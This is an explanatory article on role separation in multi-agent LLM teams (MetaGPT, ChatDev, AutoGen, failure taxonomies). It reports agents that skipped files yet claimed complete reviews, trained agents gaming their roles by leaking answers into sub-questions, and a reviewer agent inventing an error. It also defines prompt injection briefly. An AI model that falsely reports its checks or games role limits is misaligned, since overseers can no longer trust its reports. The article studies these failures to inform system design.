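# Does rigid role separation make multi-agent LLM systems safer or more brittle?

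## Teams of language-model agents and how they are organised

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), exchange messages or share files to do one task. In a *fixed-role system*, the designer assigns each agent's role before the run. For example, one agent plans, another writes the code and a third tests it. In a *free-form team*, the agents work from a shared record and divide the work among themselves as they go. It is not obvious which is safer, because a fixed role can stop one agent's mistake from doing damage elsewhere but can also stop the agent that notices the mistake from fixing it.

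### Agents

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot open a file or run a program. An *agent* is a language model with instructions, a memory of its run and usually some tools, inside a program that calls the model again and again until the task is over. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, break one turn of this loop into steps. The agent receives an observation x_t and retrieves from its memory m_t whatever bears on it. The model reasons about both, draws up a plan and picks an action u_t. A tool carries out the action and returns a result o_t. Then the agent updates its memory:

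m_{t+1} = ψ(m_t, h_t), where h_t = (x_t, u_t, o_t)

Here ψ is the rule for adding new experience to old, which can be as crude as appending everything to one long text. The next step starts from m_{t+1}, so a wrong result in memory can affect every later step. In a team, some observations are messages from other agents, whose mistakes can enter memory in the same way.

### Why designers split the work

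In June 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, came to see the point of running several prompts in parallel after reading an engineering account of the multi-agent research tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had long wondered why anyone would do this when one carefully written prompt to a strong model usually gives something useful.

The most obvious reason to use a team of agents is to save time. Carlini points out in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that one session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can do only one thing at a time. A large project has many bugs that different agents can work on at once, and he ran 16 copies of the model in parallel.

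Limited context is another reason to divide work among agents. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account, its *context window*, and a long job fills it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes how every file the agent reads and every tangent it follows stays in the window, which slows the responses and raises the cost. A programmer adding a feature, for example, may need to know how an existing service handles logins. A separate agent can trace that through the code in its own window and return only the answer. Qi and colleagues add that an agent's instructions start to conflict when it has to hold too many skills and aims.

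Some designers want a second agent to review the work, because an agent that reviews its own work can see its earlier reasoning and may simply confirm it. For this reason, the teams in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), an experiment in which agents write product reports, have one agent that writes and another that uses tools to criticise the work.

Separate agents can also have different permissions. An agent that reads web pages does not need permission to delete files. *Global Coherence* (2026) reports that TeamBench, a test suite for agent teams, gives its Planner, Executor and Verifier different permissions. Software enforces this separation, so it does not depend only on the wording of the instructions.

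### Fixed roles: MetaGPT and ChatDev

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for fixed roles, and both imitate a software company.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) borrows *standard operating procedures* from human firms, which use them to divide a job into stages and specify what each stage must deliver. The system has five roles. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a document listing user stories and requirements. The Architect turns that document into a design with a file list, data structures and interface definitions. The Project Manager splits the design into tasks, the Engineer writes the code and the QA (quality assurance) Engineer writes tests. Each role has its own instructions and tools. For example, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can execute code.

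MetaGPT's agents communicate by publishing documents and diagrams in a set format to a common message pool, rather than by chatting. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work only once it has received everything it depends on. Hong and colleagues justified the format by comparing free conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. They also wanted to avoid the small talk, such as greetings and questions about lunch, that could occur in looser role-playing systems.

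*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept the conversation between agents but fixed its order, dividing development into design, coding and testing, and each phase into smaller subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask, an instructor that says what to do and an assistant that proposes a solution. In the design phase, the pair is a chief executive and a chief technology officer, two of the seven roles that *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists for the system. Each pair talks until the agents agree, two successive changes leave the code unchanged, or ten rounds have passed. Only the solution, not the conversation, goes on to the next phase. This keeps the later agents' context short, but it also means that they do not see which doubts came up earlier.

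Both designs allow some departure from a strict one-way sequence. ChatDev's assistant may briefly reverse roles and ask the instructor for a missing detail, such as the exact name of a software library, before answering. MetaGPT's Engineer runs tests on its own code and may retry up to three times. Hong and colleagues added that loop because their first versions missed errors during review.

The job titles suggest a staff of different experts, but the specialists are often one model under different instructions. Qian and colleagues write the two members of a pair as

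I = ρ(LLM, P_I) and A = ρ(LLM, P_A)

where P_I and P_A are the instructor's and the assistant's instructions and ρ is the act of giving them to the model. The LLM is the same in both formulas; in their experiments it was ChatGPT-3.5. A "tester" of this kind has no training in testing that the "programmer" lacks, and if the model misunderstands a piece of mathematics, it is likely to do so under both titles. There are exceptions. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* fills each role at random from five models by different makers.

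Hong and colleagues hoped that agents with domain expertise would check intermediate results and so keep one agent's fabrications from spreading to the others. In an experiment on two tasks, they added roles one by one. The Engineer alone scored 1.0 on a four-point scale for whether the program ran, and a team of four scored 4.0. Manual corrections fell from 10 to 2.5, and the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. But each new role also added an agent that produced another document, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of doing more of it.

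Qian and colleagues deleted the role descriptions from their agents' instructions but kept the number of agents the same. The share of programs that compiled and ran fell from 88% to 58%, and overall quality fell further than after any other change they tried. They explained that a programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role included a preference for them, and wrote command-line programs when that line was removed. This makes the result weaker support for dividing labour, because the deleted text included a preference about the product as well as a job, and one agent working alone could have followed that preference.

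Each group also reported beating the other's system, using its own tasks and measures. Qian and colleagues attributed their advantage to dialogue, in which agents propose and refine code, whereas MetaGPT's agents follow instructions that human experts wrote in advance. The two groups were therefore already disagreeing over a version of the rigidity question, even though both systems had fixed roles. All these figures are dated, because later models far outperform the ones used.

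### Free-form work: group conversation and shared files

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit for building many kinds of agent team. In one of its patterns, the dynamic group chat, all agents see the same conversation and speak in no fixed order. A manager repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to the others. The manager uses a language model to choose each speaker based on the conversation so far, so a critic can come in after the first draft or after the fifth.

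An AutoGen group chat leaves the order of work open, but the developer still creates the agents, usually as a fixed set, and can give each one a role. In a small pilot of 12 tasks, Wu and colleagues found that the manager chose speakers better when its prompt treated the chat as role play. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) groups AutoGen with ChatDev and MetaGPT as systems whose structure people design before the run.

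Agents that coordinate through a shared file come closer to a team without roles. Engineers at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, gave all agents equal roles in the simplest design they tried. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were working on, chose a task and updated the file. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the engineers added a lock to stop two agents from choosing the same task. An agent had to claim the file before changing it and release it afterwards.

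Carlini used a similar method to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder, for example one named after the part of the code that handles "if" statements. If another agent tries to claim the same task, the version-control software forces it to pick a different one. After claiming a task, an agent does the work, merges it with everyone else's changes and removes its file. No agent assigns tasks, and Carlini set up no other way for the agents to communicate. Real teams often mix the two designs, though, and Carlini gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

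Dochkina describes a range of designs that differ in how agents get their roles. At one end, a coordinator assigns every role. In a middle design, the agents work in a fixed order, and each reads its predecessors' finished work before choosing its own role or sitting out. Further along, all agents announce their intentions before deciding. At the far end, they choose simultaneously, guided only by a record of who did what on earlier tasks.

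### Who can talk to whom

The *topology* of a system is the pattern of permitted messages: who can send to whom. Four patterns cover most of the designs here.

In a *chain*, each agent passes its work to the next. ChatDev's phases form a chain. MetaGPT's agents also work in a chain, but later agents can look up earlier documents in a common pool. A *handoff* is the passing of work or evidence from one agent to the next, and it can fail even when both agents do their jobs. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), the worker has to save its final product in the agreed file that the reviewer reads, so good work saved in another file goes unreviewed.

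In a *star*, all messages go through one agent at the centre. Wu and colleagues describe a team that answers questions about supply chains with a Commander, a Writer and a Safeguard. The Writer sends code to the Commander, which asks the Safeguard whether it is safe. The Commander runs the code if the Safeguard clears it and otherwise sends the problem back to the Writer. An agent that assigns subtasks to others and collects their results, as the Commander does, is an *orchestrator*. Wu and colleagues reported that, on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, this team detected unsafe code better than a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. The team's F1, a score lowered by both missed dangers and false alarms, was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with the weaker GPT-3.5.

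A *hierarchy* has several levels of authority. Lin describes one that Cursor built, in which planners study the code and create tasks. Planners can start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers carry out the tasks without talking to one another, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

In a *flat* team, no agent has authority over another, and any agent can reach the rest, directly or through something they all read. A flat team can still have roles. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* runs the same four worker roles in a flat team and under a manager. In both versions, every agent reads a common record and adds its output to it. Roles and topology are separate choices, so if an experiment changes both at once, readers cannot tell which one mattered.

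### A Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer

A team of three agents illustrates the choice between roles and no roles. In *Argus* (2026), a system for long tasks, a Planner writes the tasks, an Engineer performs them, and a Reviewer can return the verdict "done", "continue" or "blocked". In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) built a version of this team for mathematics and science problems, using the same model for all three agents, to study how such a team recovers from a wrong first answer.

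Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 5 nor 7. The Planner breaks the problem down, and its instructions forbid it to compute or to state an answer. Its plan is to start from 999, subtract the multiples of 5 and the multiples of 7, then add back the multiples of 35, which were subtracted twice. The Executor finds 199 multiples of 5 and 142 of 7, skips the last step and answers 658. The right answer is 686, since there are 28 multiples of 35.

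The Reviewer now reads the answer, 658. If it approves, the answer goes to an evaluator model outside the team that has the reference solution. The evaluator returns a fail and a hint, and all three agents see both in the next cycle. If the Reviewer declines, the agents start another cycle with only their own discussion to guide them. They have six cycles in all. A Reviewer that spots the missing step can send the work back at once, but one that suspects an error and cannot find it may hold the answer until the cycles run out.

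In the version without roles, the same three agents take turns in the same order, and each receives the same instruction: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." Each also gets the problem, the discussion so far and its place in the order, and must give its best current answer. The agent that takes the Planner's turn can now solve the whole problem and may reach 686 on its own. The next agent can check that answer, redo the work or introduce an error. Yang and colleagues still let the third agent decide when to submit the answer.

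## What role separation, safety and brittleness mean

When Yang and colleagues deleted the role descriptions of their three agents, the third agent was still the only one that could decide when to submit an answer. So it is not enough to ask whether a team has roles. Agents can differ in what their designer tells them to do, what they can express, what they can do and what they can see, and a designer can change any of these without changing the others.

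### Four kinds of role separation

- *Role prompt* (what the designer tells the agent to do). Nothing forces Yang and colleagues' Planner, for example, to obey its instruction not to state an answer.
- *Message format* (what the agent can express). A *typed interface* is a rule in software that accepts only messages or tool calls of a declared format, or only in a declared order. A Planner behind such an interface might have to return a list of steps, with no field for an answer.
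- *Permissions and decision rights* (what the agent can do). Permissions cover tools and files. A *decision right* is the power to approve, submit, stop or commit something on behalf of the team, such as a Reviewer's power to submit the answer.
- *Information* (what the agent can see). An agent may see the whole record of the run, only the previous agent's message, or only the final product.

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) use a similar division in a forecasting experiment. They distinguish between the information available to a team, the rules of coordination (including message formats, topology and authority), and the agents with their prompts. They point out that two teams can have the same topology and still differ in who may accept an answer. They count tools as information, but it helps to treat the power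 to act as a permission, because a tool that deletes files carries risks that a tool for reading them does not.

The four kinds can vary independently, but it is easy to change more than one by accident. In one version of their team, Yang and colleagues imposed strict message formats. The Executor then received the Planner's structured plan but not the text around it, so the new format also reduced what the Executor could see. To separate the two effects, they ran another version with the shared history restored. The role prompts caused a similar problem because they also contained the slot through which the evaluator's feedback reached the agents. Deleting the prompts without preserving that slot would have removed the feedback too, and the effect of losing it would have been mistaken for the effect of roles.

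### Three hard cases

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a Planner instructed not to state an answer did so anyway in 18% of first cycles on competition mathematics when it ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It never did so on the other two models. In that 18% of cycles, there was a role prompt but no real role separation, at least for the Planner.

A formula from Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, helps to explain why a prompt cannot guarantee obedience. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Cao and colleagues measure the effect of a role prompt on a token v by comparing two probabilities:

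u(h, v) = log p(v | h, s_r) − log p(v | h, s_0)

Here h is the text so far, s_r is the role prompt and s_0 is a neutral prompt with the role removed. The role makes token v more likely when u is positive and less likely when u is negative. Rearranging gives p(v | h, s_r) = p(v | h, s_0) · e^u. For example, if a Planner would begin to state its answer with probability 0.90 under the neutral prompt, a u of −3 lowers that to about 0.045. Because e^u can be tiny but never zero, a prompt can make a forbidden answer rare but can't rule it out. A typed interface can, because software rejects the message no matter how likely the model was to write it.

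The interface, though, restricts only the messages an agent can send, not the work it can do. Suppose a Planner whose format has no answer field is given the earlier problem of counting the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 5 nor 7. It could write this plan: "Start from 999, subtract 199, subtract 142, add 28." The plan doesn't state the answer, but it leaves only the final sum to do. When Yang and colleagues removed the answer field, their Planners stopped stating final answers. Yet an LLM judge still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of the first cycles it examined, depending on the model.

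Cao and colleagues found the same evasion in a system of two agents. A Decomposer sees a question and supporting passages and splits the question into simpler ones, which a much weaker Solver answers. They trained the system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when the final answer was right. The share of sub-questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%. When they added a penalty for drifting from the role, 86% of the gain in accuracy from training disappeared. Training caused the rise and the models were small, so the 60% is weak evidence about larger agents that work from prompts alone. But an interface that accepts any question would have accepted every sub-question that contained the answer.

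A designer who wants to stop the Planner from doing the Executor's work has to restrict its information as well. A Planner that does not know the upper limit is 1,000 cannot work out the count, though it may also write a worse plan. Restricting information has limits, because an agent can fall back on what its model learned in training. Cao and colleagues tested a Reader whose job was to answer yes-or-no questions from a passage. When they replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer, the Reader's answer matched the new passage 86% of the time before reinforcement learning and 54% afterwards, close to the 51% they would expect from a Reader that ignored the passage.

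The remaining case is a Reviewer that sees only text. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email a slide deck to a group. The agent sends it, and a judge that reads the record of the run sees a routine internal email. But the group includes an address outside the company, which a checker finds only by looking up the group's members. A Reviewer that sees only the record could have full authority to stop the email but no reason to do so.

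A Reviewer that sees everything the worker saw can also miss errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks, points out that checkers often share the worker's information, so a false value can mislead both. It cites a test with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A useful Reviewer therefore needs a separate source of evidence, such as the group's membership list. Separating information can weaken a check if the Reviewer gets less information than the worker, but can strengthen it if the Reviewer gets different information.

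### Stated roles and binding roles

Researchers studied organised teams of software agents long before language models could serve as the agents. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) presents Moise+, a model that describes an organisation in three parts, and illustrates it with a soccer team.

The *structural* specification lists the roles, the groups and the links between roles. For example, the coach has authority over the players, and a defence has one goalkeeper and three backs. Authority over an agent implies permission to communicate with it, which implies permission to know about it. The *functional* specification breaks a shared goal into smaller ones and bundles them into missions. To score, the team must get the ball to midfield, then into the attacking area, and then kick it at the goal. The *deontic*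 specification connects the other two by stating which missions each role may or must take on. A middle player must take on the mission of getting the ball in midfield and passing it to an attacker, while the goalkeeper may decide that the team should start the move.

Hübner and colleagues define a role as a set of constraints that an agent "ought to follow", and state that their paper does not cover whether agents will follow them. A role prompt doesn't ensure that an agent will follow its role either. Yang and colleagues call such a prompt the "degenerate case" of these older models, since it states duties in prose with nothing to make them binding.

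Three years later, the same researchers wrote software to close part of the gap. In Hübner, Sichman and Boissier's *S-Moise+* (2005), an agent must request a role from a manager program, which refuses if the role is incompatible with one the agent already has. Another component delivers messages only along permitted links. But the software does not enforce authority. Hübner and colleagues thought that making one agent obey another would probably require changing how the agents reason. An agent could also bypass the message limits by connecting directly to the communication layer.

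*Electronic institutions* are another early design, in which software agents meet under explicit rules, for instance to hold an auction. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) describes how agents called governors pass on a message only if it is a legal next move. The paper proposes a looser arrangement that lets agents break some rules. One set of formulas detects a violation, and another obliges an enforcing agent to act on it. In the paper's example, an agent that smokes where smoking is illegal loses 50 units of credit.

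Researchers in this field use *regimentation* to mean making violations impossible, and often reserve "enforcement" for detecting and punishing them. In work on language-model agents, however, an *enforced role* usually means that software prevents the agent from overstepping the role's limits.

Regimentation makes violations impossible, but some duties cannot be enforced this way. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of returning a library book within two weeks. A library can refuse to lend a book, but it cannot prevent a borrower from returning it late. The same is true of "The Reviewer must check the work". A typed interface can require the Reviewer to fill in a field called "checks performed", but the agent can do so without checking anything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which coding agents skipped files they were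 supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

Punishment may also work less well on language-model agents. Taking away credit deters an agent that acts to keep its credit, and it is not obvious that a language model acts that way during a run. Undoing a violation doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a rule against throwing a six with a die. The system can forbid the throw entirely, or allow it and reverse any six that comes up. Similarly, a coding team could let any agent edit any file and reverse the edits that break a test, which would restrict agents less than giving each one its own files.

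The worry about rigidity appears in this older work too. Hübner and colleagues warned that an organisation can be too flexible to help its agents reach their shared goal, or so rigid that it removes their autonomy. Aldewereld and colleagues accepted an earlier argument that violations can sometimes benefit the whole system. Grossi and colleagues noted that people often assume regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and efficient, and that researchers rarely study such assumptions formally.

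### Four meanings of "safer"

A safer team might be one that has fewer accidental failures, such as wrong answers, broken code and deleted files. Most experiments on agent teams measure the share of tasks completed correctly, which captures only some of these failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a run can take harmful actions and still reach the correct final state.

A safer team might also have less conflict between its agents, such as two agents overwriting each other's changes or each waiting for the other to act. Conflict and failure don't always occur together, because agents can argue before reaching the right answer or agree immediately on a wrong one.

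An outside attacker may try to hijack an agent by *prompt injection*, planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions. Safety in this sense depends on how much damage the attacker can do through one agent. Designers can limit that damage by *least privilege*, giving each agent only the permissions its job requires.

Finally, a safer system complies less often with harmful requests from its own users. A team fails by this standard if it carries out a harmful request, however well it does so.

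The same design can improve one of these kinds of safety and worsen another. Suppose each agent sees only a small piece of the task and has only the permissions for that piece. An attacker who hijacks one agent gains little. But if a user's request is harmful, each piece may look innocent, so the agents may have no reason to refuse. Whether role separation makes a system safer therefore depends on which kind of separation and which kind of safety is meant.

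### Brittleness

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how complex systems cope with surprise, describes brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past the limits of what it can handle (*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, 2016). People often use the word more loosely, to mean that a system fails a lot.

Resilience is usually treated as the opposite of brittleness, but it also has several meanings. Woods (2015) distinguishes four in *Four concepts for resilience*. *Rebound* is a return to normal after a shock, as when a team recovers from a wrong first answer. *Robustness* is the ability to absorb disturbances, and a team that resends malformed messages is robust to one type of disturbance. *Graceful extensibility*, which Woods treats as the true opposite of brittleness, is the ability to stretch when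 a surprise challenges the system's limits. For example, an agent might notice that a website it relies on has disappeared and look for another source, even though no one assigned it that job. *Sustained adaptability* is the capacity to keep adapting as conditions change, for example as new models and tools replace old ones. An experimenter can measure rebound and robustness by planting known faults. Graceful extensibility is harder to measure because an event the designer has prepared for is no longer a surprise.

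We can call a team of agents brittle if a small fault or an unforeseen case makes its performance drop sharply and it has no way to recover. Suppose the Executor in the counting problem finds the right answer, 686, but leaves a closing bracket out of its message, and the software rejects it. If the agent can send the message again, the team loses a few seconds. If it has no retries left and the run ends without an answer, the team was brittle. A team that cannot do the mathematics has low performance, which is different from brittleness.

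Brittleness concerns the drop S_0 − S_f, where S_0 is the share of ordinary runs that end well. S_f is the share that end well when the same runs contain a small fault f, counted after the team has had a chance to repair it. A team that falls from 0.95 to 0.20 is brittle, while one that falls from 0.60 to 0.55 is mediocre but not brittle. The proportion lost also matters. A fall from 0.30 to 0.05 is smaller in points than a fall from 0.90 to 0.60, but it eliminates most of the team's successes.

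A brittle team can still be the better choice. If a fraction q of runs contain the fault, the average share that end well is

(1 − q) · S_0 + q · S_f

With the numbers above, the brittle team does better on average unless the fault affects more than half of all runs. But this calculation treats all failures as equally bad. A run that stops with an error message may only waste time, whereas a *silent failure*, which gives no sign of an error when it happens, can put a wrong result into use. A strict interface that halts the run at the first malformed message could therefore make a team both more brittle and safer.

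A system with good past results can still be brittle. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods says that reliability describes past performance and predicts future performance only if conditions stay the same.

Woods (2016) also describes three ways systems become brittle. A system can use up its capacity to respond while problems keep growing. It can get stuck in an old approach despite evidence that the world has changed. Or its parts can work at cross-purposes, with each group meeting its own responsibilities in a way that makes the others' harder to meet. This last pattern arises even when everyone does their assigned job, so roles alone may not prevent conflict. Woods's cases include hospitals and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, so applying these patterns to language-model agents is an analogy that experiments need to test.

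### The argument for separation

The case for fixed roles as protection against accidents and conflict has three premises:

- A1. Many failures of agent teams come from overlapping or unclear responsibility.
- A2. Fixed roles and typed interfaces remove that overlap.
- A3. They add fewer failures than they remove.

The conclusion is that separation makes failures rarer overall. A3 alone would establish this, and A1 and A2 give a reason to expect that separation removes many failures. The argument does not cover hijacked agents. For them, the case for separation is that it limits permissions, and this would hold even if the agents never confused their responsibilities.

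It would be evidence against A1 if most failed runs had causes other than unclear responsibility. For example, if a single agent using the same model misreads a piece of mathematics as often as a team does, unclear responsibility did not cause the team's failure. Researchers would have to examine why runs failed as well as how many did.

A2 would be in doubt if agents kept doing one another's work despite their roles. The Planner that puts the whole calculation into its plan is a small example, but its importance depends on how often this happens and whether it does any harm. A2 would also fail if roles stopped two agents from doing the same job but left some necessary job unassigned.

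Testing A3 requires counting all failures with and without separation, including new ones such as rejected messages, lost context and runs that never finish. Leaving out unfinished runs would make strict interfaces look better than they are, which is why Yang and colleagues decided before collecting their data to count runs with unreadable messages as wrong. The teams being compared also need the same information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a proof that when two designs differ in tools, retrieved material or transcript length as well as in structure, a difference in results cannot be attributed to the structure. It is less clear whether the teams should also do equal amounts of work. Yang and colleagues gave each team the same budget of model calls. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov capped the length of each reply but let the total vary, because they consider the amount of text a team processes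 part of its design. A design could pass under one of these limits and fail under the other.

### The argument that separation causes brittleness

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- B1. Agents outside a role can catch and repair errors made within it.
- B2. Fixed roles take away the information or authority that this requires.
- B3. Designers cannot foresee every case, so they cannot build in every repair in advance.

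Fixed roles therefore turn some repairable errors into failures. This does not contradict A1 or A2, because responsibilities in a free-form team may well be unclear, and clarifying them may still prevent some repairs. Those lost repairs are among the added failures in A3, so both arguments bear on A3.

B1 would look doubtful if agents with full information and authority rarely noticed one another's errors, which could plausibly happen when they all run on one model and share its blind spots. B1 would also look doubtful if the agents spoiled correct answers as often as they fixed wrong ones, so a fair test has to count both kinds of change.

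B2 depends heavily on the kind of separation. A role prompt alone may discourage an agent from using its information or authority, but it removes neither. ChatDev removes information by passing only each phase's solution to the next. Giving a Reviewer the sole right to submit removes that authority from every other agent. A role can also create a path for repair, as when a Reviewer can send work back. The most direct test of B2 is to keep the roles and restore only the missing information or authority. If the team repairs no more errors as a result, B2's explanation is wrong.

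Few people would deny the first half of B3. Woods (2019) describes systems that are robust to the disturbances their designers planned for and fragile to the rest. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods writes that he has warned about brittleness in autonomous systems since 1987 and complains that people have played it down by expecting the next advance in AI to remove it. But the premise matters only if unforeseen cases are common or serious enough, and a general fallback, such as stopping and asking a person, can cover many of them. B3 would also give no reason to prefer free-form teams if they failed just as badly in those cases. To find out, an experimenter would have to expose both kinds of team to a fault that neither designer had planned for and compare how much each team's performance dropped.

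## What studies of failed runs show

The case for role separation starts from premise A1, that many failures of agent teams come from overlapping or unclear responsibility. Researchers can check this by reading the records of failed runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read such records for seven systems and sorted the problems into 14 *failure modes*. They call the list MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), and later researchers often use or dispute it.

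### How the researchers built MAST

Six experts began with 150 *traces*, the full logs of runs, from five systems. A trace averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours reading. They described what they saw without a list of expected failures, compared their descriptions, and stopped when they found nothing new in further traces.

Next, three annotators labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. They did this three times, with 15 traces in all, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

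κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached an average kappa of 0.88 in the final rounds.

A language model, OpenAI's o1, then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces. On traces that humans had also labelled, it agreed with them 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two annotators who usually answer "absent" will often agree by chance. The model missed 23% of the failures that humans had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were not in the human labels. The shares of the rarest modes are the least certain, because a few wrong labels can change them a lot.

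### The fourteen failure modes

The figures below come from the October 2025 version of the paper; earlier versions give different ones. They add up to 100%, so each is a share of all failure labels rather than of runs. For example, repeated steps account for 15.7% of the labels.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
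| System design | Disobeying the task | 11.8% |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
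| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Wrong verification | 9.1% |
| Verification | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% |

An agent disobeys its role when it ignores the duties or limits the designer gave it, for example by doing another agent's job. The low figure of 1.5% does not measure unclear responsibility in general, because the label only applies where there is a role to disobey. Two agents that follow vague instructions and end up doing the same work would not be counted. The rate of disobedience also depends on the model. In 100 runs of ChatDev with CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, agents disobeyed their roles in 45. With the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they did so in 4.

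One example of role disobedience comes from HyperAgent, a software-repair team with a Planner, a Navigator that searches the code, an Editor and an Executor. While looking for the code behind a bug in a plotting library, the Navigator also worked out a possible fix, which was not its job. It then sent the Planner the code but not the fix. Cemri and colleagues labelled this both role disobedience and withholding information. A supporter of strict roles could say that the Navigator should have kept to searching, while a critic could say that the team lost a possible fix because the Navigator reported only what the Planner had asked for.

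Agents can also withhold information when both keep to their roles. In a team built for AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, a Phone Agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the Supervisor. The Supervisor didn't request it, and its logins kept failing.

Disobeying the task means breaking a requirement of the job itself, which a single agent could also do. For example, a user asked ChatDev for a word game with a new random word each day and no fixed word list, and it delivered a program with a fixed list.

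Agents may not know when to stop because none of them is responsible for deciding that the work is done, but in one of the paper's examples the cause looks more like rigidity. The agents' roles were clear but did not allow for a problem with no answer. In this two-agent mathematics team, built with AG2, the successor to AutoGen, the assistant correctly said that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. The other agent, whose job was to keep the assistant working, told it to continue. The assistant explained again and received the same instruction.

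Agents with the same role can also ignore each other's input. In a peer-review system, two agents had to calculate how long a painter would need to finish 7 remaining rooms at 7 hours each. One answered 14 hours and the other correctly answered 49. When the first agent reviewed the other's solution, it reported a nonexistent calculation error, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 and repeated its answer of 14. The run was labeled with two failures, ignoring another agent's input and wrong verification.

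Missing or wrong verification accounts for 17.3% of labels. Assigning an agent to verify the work was evidently not enough, because many of the systems had a verifier that checked only superficial things, such as whether code compiled or still contained "to do" comments. A chess program from ChatDev passed its review phases with bugs that appeared as soon as it ran, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

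### Two attempts at repair

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix some of these failures. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had addressed all the user's requirements. The researchers rewrote the role prompts to give the senior agent the final say. The success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

That is 11 tasks instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the new prompts, the tester also had to look for edge cases and not settle for superficial ones, which may have helped regardless of who had the final say. The chief executive's authority was only a sentence in its prompt, so the change clarified the role but did not enforce it.

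A second change let the work go back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, up to a maximum number of rounds. Success rose to 40.6%, or 13 tasks. Supporters of separation would recommend giving one agent this clear authority to decide, but the change also gave the team more chances to correct itself, as critics of separation would recommend. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, neither change made much difference. The score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with repeated revision.

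The experiment on the mathematics team tested role separation more directly. In one version, the researchers replaced the team's two agents with a Problem Solver that reasoned in words, a Coder that wrote programs and a Verifier that alone could end the discussion. In another, they kept the original two agents and improved the prompt, mainly by adding a section on checking the answer. Each version attempted 200 school-level problems six times.

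With GPT-4, the three-role team scored 85.5%, against 84.75% for the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. The improved prompt, which told the existing agents to check their work, scored 89.75%. With GPT-4o, the new roles raised the score from 84.25% to 88.83%, but the improved prompt reached 89.0% without them. So adding specialised roles was not better than improving the prompt with either model, and it was clearly worse with GPT-4.

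### MetaGPT and ChatDev compared

MetaGPT's agents exchange documents, while ChatDev's talk in pairs. When both systems used GPT-4o to attempt the same 100 programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures from system design and from misalignment between agents than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's standard procedures keep its agents to the specification, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more errors.

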